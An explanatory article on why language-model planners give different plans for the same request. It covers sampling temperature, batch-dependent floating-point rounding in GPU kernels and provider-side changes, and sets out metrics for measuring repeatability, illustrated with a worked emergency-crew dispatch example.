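# Nondeterminism and Repeatability in Language-Model Planning for High-Stakes Tasks

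## What is a language-model planner, and what does repeatability mean?

A language-model planner is a computer system that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to produce a plan. The plan may be a sequence of actions, or an assignment of jobs to people, vehicles or robots, which is called task allocation. Researchers have built such planners mainly for robots, but a dispatcher could use one to send crews to emergencies. These planners are attractive because a person can describe the job in ordinary language without spelling out common-sense details. However, the same request, made twice, may produce two different plans. A task is high-stakes if a bad plan can cause death, injury, or serious or irreversible loss. In such a task, the difference between the two plans may determine who gets help first.

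A small case makes this concrete. A dispatcher has three crews, A, B and C, and three incidents, each of which needs one crew. The travel times in minutes are:

| | Incident 1 | Incident 2 | Incident 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew A | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Crew B | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Crew C | 8 | 9 | 6 |

Crew A can go to any of three incidents, crew B to either of the two that remain, and crew C to the last, which makes six possible assignments. In the table below, A1 means crew A goes to incident 1.

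| Assignment | Wait at 1 | Wait at 2 | Wait at 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 B2 C3 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| A1 B3 C2 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 18 |
| A2 B1 C3 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 19 |
| A2 B3 C1 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 20 |
| A3 B1 C2 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 24 |
| A3 B2 C1 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 25 |

All six plans are valid because the crews can carry them out and they break no stated constraint. They differ in plan quality, which is how good a valid plan is by some stated measure. Two plans tie for the lowest total waiting time, at 18 minutes, but the first gets a crew to incident 2 a minute sooner and the second gets one to incident 3 a minute sooner. If the dispatcher cared most about the longest single wait instead, the plan with a total wait of 19 minutes would be best, since nobody in it waits more than 7 minutes.

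### Writing a plan and searching for one

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives the length of a token for Claude as about 3.5 English characters. The model takes in the request and everything it has written so far, then computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The temperature setting controls how likely the software is to pick a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

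Suppose the model has written "Crew A to incident 1, crew B to incident". The next token could be 2 or 3. Both lead to an 18-minute plan, so their probabilities might be close, such as 0.55 and 0.45. Crew C will then probably get the remaining incident, so this one token largely determines which of the two incidents gets its crew a minute sooner than it would under the other plan. Nothing in the procedure itself prevents the model from naming the same crew twice. Many current models first write pages of intermediate working, where they may add up the totals, so the token that determines the plan can appear long before the answer begins.

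A language model can look beyond the next word, even though it outputs a plan one token at a time. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) examined the internal computations of one Claude model and found that, when writing verse, it arrives at possible rhyme words first and then writes the line that leads to one of them. Token-by-token output therefore reveals little about how much computation goes into each token.

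A solver, by contrast, is a conventional program that searches for a valid or optimal plan in a formally stated problem. For the crews, it would receive the table of travel times, the rule of one crew per incident and the instruction to minimise the total. It could then compare the six sums. It would break the tie with a fixed rule, such as keeping the first plan found, so it would return the same plan on Monday and on Friday.

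Larger problems need a formal language, and the standard one is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a truck in Paris that has to deliver a package to London. One file defines the kinds of object and the available actions, such as driving between connected cities. A second file gives the particular truck, package and cities, the starting state and the goal. A solver then searches for actions that lead from the start to the goal, in this case loading the package, driving and unloading it. In this literature, the word "planner" alone usually means a solver. Corrêa and colleagues point out that language-model planning guarantees neither soundness nor completeness, which means that it may produce invalid plans and may find no plan where one exists.

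Language models can still be good at planning. On 360 newly generated tasks in which any valid plan counted as a solution, Corrêa and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best solver solved 234. GPT-3.5, which is a few years older, solved none. Solvers are still much better when the plan must be the shortest possible, and they cost far less to run.

A solver's guarantees also apply only to the problem as someone has written it down. Byrd, Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*, argue that it is often impossible to write a complete formal description of a complex or unfamiliar environment. They tested a four-legged robot with an arm on ten real-world tasks, some of which involved ambiguous human requests. A language model alone succeeded on 50% of them and a solver alone on 30%. Ten tasks is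 a small sample, but it shows why people accept a planner whose plans vary, because the repeatable alternative may not be able to represent the task at all.

### From an instruction to a team of robots

An early system for robot teams shows how many separate decisions one plan can contain. Kannan, Venkatesh and Min (2023), in *SMART-LLM*, used a language model to turn one household instruction into a program for up to four robots with different skills. The work proceeds in four stages:

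1. Task decomposition. The model receives the instruction, a list of the objects in the room, a list of everything robots can do, and a few worked examples. It splits the job into sub-tasks and puts them in order. An instruction to turn off two lamps and watch television becomes separate pieces of work for the lamps and the television.
2. Coalition formation. The model compares the skills each sub-task needs with the skills each robot has. A robot qualifies if the needed skills are a subset of its own. If no robot qualifies, the model looks for a team whose pooled skills cover the need, or adds a second robot where an object is too heavy for one.
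3. Task allocation. The model assigns particular robots to each sub-task and writes the result as executable Python code.
4. Execution. An interpreter runs the code, which calls the robots' built-in skills, in parallel where the order allows.

The first three stages depend on language-model output, and each stage feeds the next. If stage one splits the job slightly differently, stage three has different parts to allocate, so a small early variation can lead to a different plan.

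Kannan and colleagues tested the system on 36 instructions in a household simulator. On the hardest category, where robots had to work in teams, the GPT-4 version succeeded 71% of the time. When they kept the model's decomposition but used a fixed rule to allocate the tasks, success fell to 14%, and with random allocation it fell to zero, so the model allocated tasks better than the simple rule did.

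They also repeated some tasks, which was unusual at the time. The easier categories gave the same results in all five runs. In the hardest category, the mean success rate was 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.40. That mean is best read loosely, because the system scores each attempt as 0 or 1 and five such scores cannot average 0.48. It must include more attempts than the description mentions. Still, the result was an early sign that a planner with a respectable average could sometimes succeed and sometimes fail at the same kind of task.

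Later designs tend to give a single model less of the work. *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning* (2026) attributes invented preconditions and inconsistent ordering in single-model systems to one model having to both break down the task and allocate the sub-tasks within a limited context. In *FLEET* (2025), the language model identifies the sub-tasks and rates how well each robot suits each one, then a conventional scheduler assigns the sub-tasks to robots.

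### Ten runs of the crew planner

A run is one complete execution of the planner on one request. In the example below, the dispatcher sends a language-model planner the same request ten times, asking it to solve the crew problem with the lowest total waiting time. The results are invented for illustration.

| Number of runs | Plan | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A1 B2 C3 | 18 |
| 3 | A1 B3 C2 | 18 |
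| 1 | A2 B1 C3 | 19 |
| 1 | A1, with crew B sent to both 2 and 3 | invalid |

The last plan leaves crew C idle while one incident waits for crew B to finish at the other. Its travel times add up to 4 + 8 + 5 = 17 minutes, so it would look like the best of the ten if judged on travel time alone. An evaluator therefore has to check that plans are valid before comparing their quality.

Real planners make this kind of error. In *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026) had language models turn an operator's commands into plans for a fleet of twenty simulated robots. In three of 13 such runs, the saved plan sent an extra robot to a pickup that another robot was already due to make. The plan format allowed this, so the plans passed the structural check, and the missions happened to finish anyway. A plan is valid only relative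 to the constraints someone has stated, so Tuzov and colleagues had to write a separate rule to catch the duplicate robot.

### Deterministic, repeatable, reproducible, reliable

People often use these four words as if they were interchangeable, and a good deal of confusion about language-model planners comes from that.

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines a deterministic algorithm as one that "given the same inputs, always produces the same outputs". This definition allows no exceptions, so a single differing run is enough to show that the crew planner is not deterministic, though ten identical runs would not have shown that it was. *Deterministic algorithm* (Black, 2004) notes that a program using "random numbers" may still behave deterministically if they come from a pseudo-random generator, a formula that yields the same series from the same starting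 point. A stochastic planner is one whose output can differ between runs on the same request, whether the cause is deliberate random choice or something else.

Repeatability is how closely the results of repeated runs agree when the request and the conditions stay the same. The term comes from metrology, the science of measurement. The field's international vocabulary, written by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines *measurement precision* as the "closeness of agreement" between repeated measurements. Repeatability is that agreement under a *repeatability condition of measurement*, which means the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, over a short period.

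Repeatability needs more care to apply to plans than to measurements, because plans can agree in one respect and differ in another. Eight of the ten crew runs give the same total of 18 minutes but disagree about where crews B and C should go, so they are repeatable in quality but not in allocation. That might be enough for someone auditing average response times, but crew B still needs to know where to go.

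The conditions can also change between runs without anyone noticing. In one session recorded by Tuzov and colleagues, an operator asked twice for the robots to form a column. The first plan placed them in single file and the second placed them side by side. The operator had given another order in between, so the two runs did not have the same conditions and the difference is not evidence of a failure of repeatability.

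Reproducibility is how closely results agree when something that should not matter changes. For JCGM, that means different locations, operators and measuring systems. For a planner, it could mean different hardware, or a second dispatcher who lists the crews in another order. A deterministic planner can have poor reproducibility. For example, it might return A1 B2 C3 every time for one phrasing and A3 B2 C1, the worst plan, every time for another. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one customer who writes "end my plan" and another who writes "cancel my subscription". The paper uses "prompt robustness" for insensitivity to such rewording and "consistency" for repeatability.

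A planner is reliable if it does what people need from it. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) adopts a standard definition of reliability, the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a given time and under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues break reliability into four parts: consistency, robustness, predictability (whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (how much harm its failures do). On this account, repeatability is only one part of reliability, and a planner can have it without the others. A planner that sent crew B to two incidents on every run would be perfectly repeatable but useless. Conversely, a planner that alternated between the two 18-minute plans would have poor repeatability, but it would never fail if the requirement is a valid plan with the lowest total.

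The planner's success rate then depends on what "as required" means. If the dispatcher requires the lowest total, the planner in the example succeeds in eight runs of ten. If any valid plan will do, it succeeds in nine. If nobody may wait more than 7 minutes, it succeeds only in the run that produced the 19-minute plan, which had looked like a lapse.

Repeatability still has a practical value that a success rate does not measure. Rabanser and colleagues compare two equally accurate systems, one that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks and another that fails on a different set each time. If a dispatch office's planner fails only when there are more incidents than crews, the office can hand those requests to a person. If it fails on different requests each time, a person has to check every plan.

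## Why does the same request produce different plans?

Part of the variation is deliberate, because the software normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. An operator can often switch this off by setting the temperature to 0. Plans may still differ because rounding errors in the model's arithmetic depend on what else the server is doing, and the model may receive different information from one run to the next.

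### Random choice of tokens

At each step, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. The software turns the logits into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $p_i$ is the probability of picking that token, and $T$ is the temperature. The sum runs over all the tokens. If only two tokens have a real chance, the formula reduces to

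$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)/T}}$$

so only the gap between the two logits matters, and the temperature divides that gap. With a gap of 1, the software picks the likelier token 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 99.3% at 0.2.

Lowering the temperature does much less for a near-tie. When the crew planner had to send crew B to incident 2 or 3, the probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.2:

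| Temperature | Likelier token, gap of 1 | Likelier token, gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 73% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 88% |

At a temperature of 0.2, which sounds cautious, the planner would still send crew B to incident 3 in about one run in four.

Some operators cannot lower the temperature. Real Python, a website for programmers, reports that Anthropic's API rejects any value other than 1 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

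Random choices can be repeated if the pseudo-random generator starts from the same number, called the seed, on every run. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* explains how to fix the seed, but describes the outputs as only "(mostly) deterministic". One difficulty is that servers move requests between slots as they work. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had to tie the generator to the request instead of the slot so that a moved request would still get the same random numbers. The larger difficulty is that the probabilities can change between runs.

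### Rounding and other people's requests

Greedy decoding can produce different text from the same prompt, even though it uses no random numbers. The logits vary slightly from run to run, and sometimes the difference is enough to change which token has the highest logit.

Computing each logit takes a very large number of multiplications and additions. Computers usually do these in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of addition affects the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds 1230 and 4 first, it gets 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 rounds to 1240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines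 Lab, gives a more extreme case in which eight numbers, added in 10,000 random orders, produced 102 different sums.

The order of the additions changes because requests share hardware. Most language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are efficient only when they have a lot to do at once, so a server groups several users' requests into a batch. The small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, called kernels, then divide the work according to the size of the batch. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a kernel that adds four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, for one request. If the request is alone, the kernel splits the sum between two processors to keep both busy, which yields (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If the batch contains four requests, each processor can take whole requests, and it adds *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* from left to right.

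Most standard kernels lack batch invariance, the property that a request's numerical result does not depend on how many other requests the server processes with it. The batch depends on when other users' requests arrive, how long they are, and how far each has progressed. A dispatcher who sends the crew request at 3 a.m. may share the server with one other user, but at 5 p.m. may share it with thirty. The logits may differ even though the text of the request is the same.

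The GPU kernels that compute a language model's next token normally combine their partial sums in a fixed order, whichever thread finishes first. Thinking Machines shows this by multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and getting exactly the same result each time. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) also states that these kernels do not add results in order of arrival. Some other GPU programs do add the results of parallel threads in whatever order they finish, and people often give this as a simpler explanation for why plans differ. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) states that thread scheduling determines the order, and Thinking Machines quotes a passage from the paper as an example of the mistake.

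If thread timing were the cause, a planner on a private machine would produce varying plans for the same request even if it handled one request at a time, whereas if batch size is the cause, its plans should be identical as long as nobody changes the hardware or software. A shared server is also deterministic in a sense, since it would return the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests from all its users, but this doesn't help the dispatcher, who controls only one of those requests.

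Thinking Machines tested the batch explanation on Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba. It gave the model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the company switched to batch-invariant kernels, which are slower, all 1,000 answers were the same.

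This is strong evidence that the kernels caused the variation, because they were what changed between the two conditions and the variation disappeared completely. It is weaker evidence about how much variation to expect, since it covers one model and one question. Counting distinct texts also overstates the disagreement. The first split, for example, did not change the facts, because Queens is part of New York City. Most of the variety arose after that split. The eight unusual answers account for at most eight of the 80 distinct texts, so the other 992 answers must have separated into at least 72 versions.

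### When a rounding error changes the choice

Rounding errors affect every logit, but most have no visible effect. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts 50 times each on four models and four kinds of chip, and recorded the probabilities instead of the text. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the probabilities varied noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9.

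Under the softmax, a small change in the gap between two tokens' logits matters most when the tokens are about equally likely. With only two tokens and a temperature of 1, a change of $\delta$ in the gap changes a token's probability by about $p(1-p)\delta$. That is 0.25$\delta$ for a token with a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.01$\delta$ for one with a probability of 0.99. At temperature 0, the change has no effect unless it is large enough to reverse the order of the top two tokens. Fu and colleagues point out that changing the temperature never reverses this order. It only widens or narrows the gap, whereas a rounding error can put the other token ahead.

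Yuan and colleagues give an example of such a reversal. In one run, the model's most likely next word was "know" at 49.75%, followed by "have" at 43.91%. In another, "have" was ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap between the two words' logits had changed by about 0.125. A change of that size would not have reversed the crew planner's choice, where the gap was 0.2, but it might have if the gap had been 0.1.

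In their main experiment, they measured how much this matters under greedy decoding by running four models in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They also varied the numerical format. BF16, which is common because it saves memory, stores each number in 16 bits and keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. FP32 uses 32 bits and keeps about seven. Adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16 gives either 1 or about 1.008, depending on the order. In FP32, both orders give the same answer.

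The most sensitive model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, which means that it writes out long intermediate working before it answers. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 configurations was:

| Format | Standard deviation of accuracy |
|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 percentage points |
| FP16 (another 16-bit format) | 5.74 percentage points |
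| FP32 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size that does not write out long reasoning, had a standard deviation of only 1.71 points in BF16. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to longer outputs, in which errors have more time to build up, and to the many near-ties they found in reasoning text.

With only 30 problems, each one is worth more than three points, so the 9.15 figure makes the effect look larger than it would on a bigger test. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about one point. Accuracy was this stable even though more than 90% of the model's answers diverged at some token between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The models were small, at 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the paper does not test whether much larger ones behave the same way.

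Most of those 12 configurations differ in hardware, so in metrological terms the experiment mainly tests reproducibility rather than repeatability. Someone who uses a model over the internet can't easily separate the two, because the provider decides which machine handles each request.

The evidence conflicts on which batch sizes cause the most variation. Yuan and colleagues found more variation with smaller batches, but Fu and colleagues found more with larger ones. Yuan's group used two or four GPUs, while Fu's used one chip and smaller batches. Both groups offer only tentative explanations, so an operator has no good reason to expect a particular batch size to eliminate the variation.

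Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a scoring step sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) notes that when two experts have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which of them the model uses. A tiny error can therefore also change the token's path through the network, well before the model chooses a word.

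### Changes around the model

Even when the model and its settings stay the same, the provider may change the system that runs it. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* says that the company may update the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year. With each answer, OpenAI returns a system fingerprint, a code that changes when the configuration does. But Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, which documents the same feature on Microsoft's service, warns that answers with the same seed and fingerprint still commonly vary, and that longer answers generally vary more.

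Faults in the system that runs a model can also make the same request produce different plans. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that affected its Claude models, which run on three kinds of hardware, in August and September 2025. A routing error sent 0.8% of the requests for one model to servers with the wrong configuration. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. A separate fault affected the step that finds the most likely tokens. It appeared only at certain batch sizes and depended on which operations ran before or after, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. In an earlier version of this problem, the software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature 0, because two parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and identified different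 tokens as the most likely.

Anthropic fixed these faults, which are not part of a model's ordinary variation. But users could not easily tell the faults from that variation, and Anthropic found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

Deliberate changes can have similar effects. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that in March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming agent, from high to medium to make it faster, then reversed the change in April. Also in April, Anthropic added an instruction to make the agent less wordy, but withdrew it four days later because it had hurt the quality of the code. Anthropic later acknowledged that the overall result looked like inconsistent quality because the changes reached different groups of users at different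 times. Developers who called the models directly were unaffected. A dispatch office that buys a finished planning product faces the same risk as the Claude Code users, because the supplier can change the instructions around the model without the office noticing.

The information that reaches the model can also change. Many planners are agents, so the model can call tools such as a map service and use the results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) mentions tool results and timing as possible sources of variation besides the model itself. Suppose the crew planner looks up travel times, and traffic has just raised crew B's journey to incident 2 from 8 minutes to 9. The plan A1 B2 C3 now totals 19 minutes and A1 B3 C2 still totals 18, so the second is the best plan and even a solver would switch to it. The planner would be right to answer the same request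 differently.

A planner that searches documents, such as past incident reports or standing orders, may also give the model different text if someone adds a document between two runs. Researchers who want to study the model alone have to remove such influences. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) used ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any remaining differences had to come from the model.

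In systems with several agents, the order of messages can also vary. If two agents work in parallel and report to a third, a delay of a few milliseconds can determine whose report the third reads first. The agents' names can matter too. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) studied groups of models in open-ended conversation and found that separate runs still differed at temperature 0. Each run added new agent names and identifiers to the conversation, and the agents' replies to one another could preserve or enlarge the early differences. For two of the models, runs differed more at temperature 0 than at some higher settings. The study examined conversations rather than plans, but planning software also inserts details such as timestamps and job numbers into its prompts. Two requests are identical only if all the text sent to the model is the same, including the parts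 the user never sees.

Sensitivity to changes in the user's wording is a reproducibility problem. Bjarnason and colleagues cite several studies in which spacing, punctuation, capitalization or the order of examples substantially changed a model's performance. This problem is separate from the ones above and would remain even if every kernel were batch-invariant.

### How a small difference becomes a different plan

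Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different token can change the rest of the text. To measure this effect, Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, then again on a server that was batching them at six requests per second, and compared the first 512 tokens of each answer. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but most pairs hardly matched after it.

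This comparison is strict, since one inserted comma makes every later position count as different. Two texts can fail to match token by token and still describe the same plan. However, some features of planning make the plan itself more likely to change.

One reason is that many plans can be equally good. If five identical crews at one station have to cover five incidents, with one crew for each, all 120 possible assignments give the same waiting times. The model still has to write one of them, and the task gives it no reason to prefer any. It may have a consistent tendency, such as assigning crews in alphabetical order, that makes one token clearly more likely than the others even though the plans are tied. Without such a tendency, both random sampling and rounding can change which plan it writes. This variation doesn't harm the people waiting when the crews are interchangeable. It does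 more harm when the plans are only nearly equal, or when they are equal on average but different for particular people, like the two 18-minute plans in the crew example.

Early choices also limit later ones. In the crew problem, the first assignment fixes the best total that the rest of the plan can reach:

| First assignment | Best total still possible |
|---|---|
| Crew A to incident 1 | 18 |
| Crew A to incident 2 | 19 |
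| Crew A to incident 3 | 24 |

A solver can go back and try another assignment for crew A, but a language model cannot erase a token, so amplification is common. It is not inevitable, because a model that writes out its working may detect a bad total and start again.

Bjarnason and colleagues traced a case in which the model did not recover. They gave a coding agent the same repair task twice at temperature 0, asking it to add a function to Django, a widely used package for building websites. The runs were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, in the model's reasoning, one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole folder, examined the code more widely and succeeded. Neither phrase was a mistake, so a reader would have had no reason to intervene at that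 point.

In these experiments, setting the temperature to 0 delayed such splits but did not prevent them. For one agent, the median position of the first difference moved from token 5 to token 56, still very early in runs of thousands of tokens.

Long plans give small chances more opportunities to occur. Suppose a plan takes 50 steps, and at each step the planner has a 99% chance of doing what it usually does. The chance that a run stays on the usual path throughout is

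$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

so about four runs in ten leave it somewhere. Two runs agree even less often, because both have to stay on the path, and the chance of that is about 37%. At 99.9% per step, a single run would stay on the path 95% of the time.

*Agentic Security* (2026), which concerns agents that test computer systems for weaknesses, uses the same reasoning to argue that the number of decisions matters far more than how predictable each one is. The arithmetic does not support this as a general rule. Halving the number of steps to 25 raises the 61% to 78%, but so does halving the chance of straying at each step, from 1% to 0.5%, because the result depends roughly on the product of the two. The paper's focus on reducing the number of decisions makes sense when lowering the temperature barely changes the risk per step, as with near-ties, because having software make a decision instead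 of the model removes that step's risk completely.

The calculation also assumes that every step is equally risky and independent of the others, which may not be true of real agents. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) ran two models repeatedly on clinical tasks, at a temperature close to 0 and at a higher one. In three of the four combinations of model and temperature, the median point at which runs diverged was the first action. For agents like these, one close decision at the start may account for more of the variation than dozens of small risks later, and shortening the plan would not help much.

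Staying on the same path is also a stricter requirement than reaching the same plan. In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) suggest asking which differences affect the work that follows. By that test, two runs that reason in different words but both send crew B to incident 2 are equivalent. If one sends crew B to incident 3 instead, the difference matters after the plan is carried out, because the next request starts with the crews in different places.

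## How is repeatability measured?

Before measuring repeatability, an evaluator has to decide when two plans count as the same. The strictest rule is that the text must be identical. Other rules ask whether the plans make the same assignment, whether they have the same effect on the people waiting, or only whether both succeed. The ten runs of the crew planner produced one of the 18-minute plans five times, the other three times, the 19-minute plan once and an invalid plan once. How well they agree depends on the rule:

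| What has to match | Runs in the largest matching group | Matching pairs, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| The assignment | 5 | 13 |
| Whether the plan is valid and has the lowest total | 8 | 29 |
| Whether the plan is valid | 9 | 36 |
| The wait at incident 1 | 9 | 36 |

Ten runs make 45 pairs. Five runs produce the same assignment, which gives 10 matching pairs, and three others share a different assignment, which gives 3 more. Only 13 of the 45 pairs therefore match, although 90% of the plans are valid and 80% have the lowest total. The variation mostly affects the callers at incidents 2 and 3, because crew A reaches incident 1 after 4 minutes in nine of the ten runs.

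The table leaves out whether the texts are identical because that depends mostly on how much the planner writes. The texts match whenever the plans do if the planner prints only the assignment in a fixed format, but if it adds a paragraph of explanation, probably no two of the ten texts will match.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* applied three such rules to the same runs, in which six models each attempted 19 tasks ten times. The models called tools, such as a calendar or an email program, in much the same order each time, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1. The arguments, the details a model passes to a tool, were less consistent, at 0.69. The closing messages were identical in fewer than 5% of cases. On tasks where a model's choice and order of tools were stable, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% on the rest. Variation in the arguments had no clear link to failure,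 and the paper calls it benign.

A dispatcher could not accept that conclusion, because a crew's destination is an argument of the tool call. Both 18-minute plans call the same dispatch tool three times, so they match perfectly on tool order, but the paper's argument score reflects their different destinations. For each pair of calls, it divides the number of details they share by the number that appear in either. "Crew B, incident 2" and "crew B, incident 3" share one detail out of three, as do the two calls for crew C. The calls for crew A are identical, so the plans score the average of 1, 1/3 and 1/3, which is 0.56.

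People can also grade how much each difference matters. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* did this for three chatbots that answered respiratory questions in two rounds. Of 150 pairs of answers from Grok 4.1, 127 were clinically consistent, 18 differed in a way that mattered and 5 contradicted each other. For ChatGPT-5.5, the figures were 141, 8 and 1. Grading comes closest to measuring the effect on a patient, but experts have to judge every pair.

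Software can compare meanings, though less precisely. It turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. It then takes the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, average this cosine over all pairs of runs and rescale the result from [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, used the same method on 15 questions about bird flu and got average scores between 0.93 and 0.97.

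The rescaling makes the similarity look higher, since a cosine of 0.86 becomes a score of 0.93 and a cosine of 0 becomes 0.5. The method also suits general advice better than plans. A sentence that sends crew B to incident 2 differs by one character from one that sends it to incident 3, so the two would probably score close to 1.

### Disagreement between runs

Pairwise disagreement is the share of pairs of runs on the same request whose plans differ. If plan $i$ appears $n_i$ times in $K$ runs, it is

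$$D = 1 - \frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i-1)}{K(K-1)}$$

For the crew planner, this gives 1 − (5×4 + 3×2)/90, or 0.71. The result is an estimate of the chance that a colleague who sent the same request would get a different plan.

Many studies instead report how often a set of runs differed at least once. That figure rises with the number of runs. Suppose a planner gives its usual plan 90% of the time and one alternative otherwise. The chance that $K$ runs are not all the same is $1 - 0.9^K - 0.1^K$:

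| Number of runs | Chance of at least one difference | Expected pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 27% | 18% |
| 5 | 41% | 18% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% |
| 30 | 96% | 18% |

Each extra run is another chance for an answer to differ from the rest, so the share of cases with any disagreement tends to rise with the number of runs. Extra runs also add pairs of answers to compare, but each pair still has an 18% chance of disagreeing, so the estimate of pairwise disagreement becomes more precise without tending to rise. A result such as "the model changed its answer in 65% of cases" therefore means little without the number of runs.

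In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, the disagreement rate is higher when counted by case than by pair of answers. Models gave a yes-or-no recommendation on each of 60 cases three times. DeepSeek-R1 gave three identical answers in 51 cases, so its answers differed in nine cases, or 15%. In each of those nine cases, two of the three pairs of answers disagree, so 18 of the 180 pairs disagree overall, or 10%.

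Some agreement also arises by chance. A model that ignored the patient and answered "urgent" at random 90% of the time would agree with itself in 82% of pairs. Statisticians correct for this with kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The random model would have a kappa of about 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

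Variation can also be estimated without repeated runs, from the model's token probabilities. Shyr and colleagues propose a score for this called internal repeatability. They use entropy to measure how spread out the probabilities are at each token, then average over the whole answer. For plans, this average can hide uncertainty about the one choice that matters. Suppose a plan has 200 tokens, of which 199 are certain and one sends crew B to incident 2 or 3 with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. That token has an entropy of 0.99 bits, so the average is about 0.005 bits. The score is then 0.999 out of 1, even though two runs would send crew B to different incidents about half the time.

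### Success on every run

If a task has a clear standard of success, an evaluator can ask how often the planner meets it every time. The measure pass^k is the probability that all of $k$ runs on the same task succeed. Rabanser and colleagues credit it to the 2024 paper behind τ-bench, a test in which agents act as customer-service staff. If each run succeeds independently with probability $p$, then pass^k is $p^k$. From $n$ runs with $c$ successes, the usual estimate is

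$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. The crew planner produced nine valid plans in ten, so its estimated pass^5 for validity is 126/252, or 0.50. For the lowest total, with eight successes, it is 56/252, or 0.22. Raising 0.9 and 0.8 to the fifth power gives 0.59 and 0.33 instead, but that shortcut comes out too high on average when the success rate is itself an estimate.

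The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. It rises with $k$, whereas pass^k falls. A planner that succeeds 80% of the time has a pass@5 above 99.9%, but this helps only if someone can recognise a good plan among the five.

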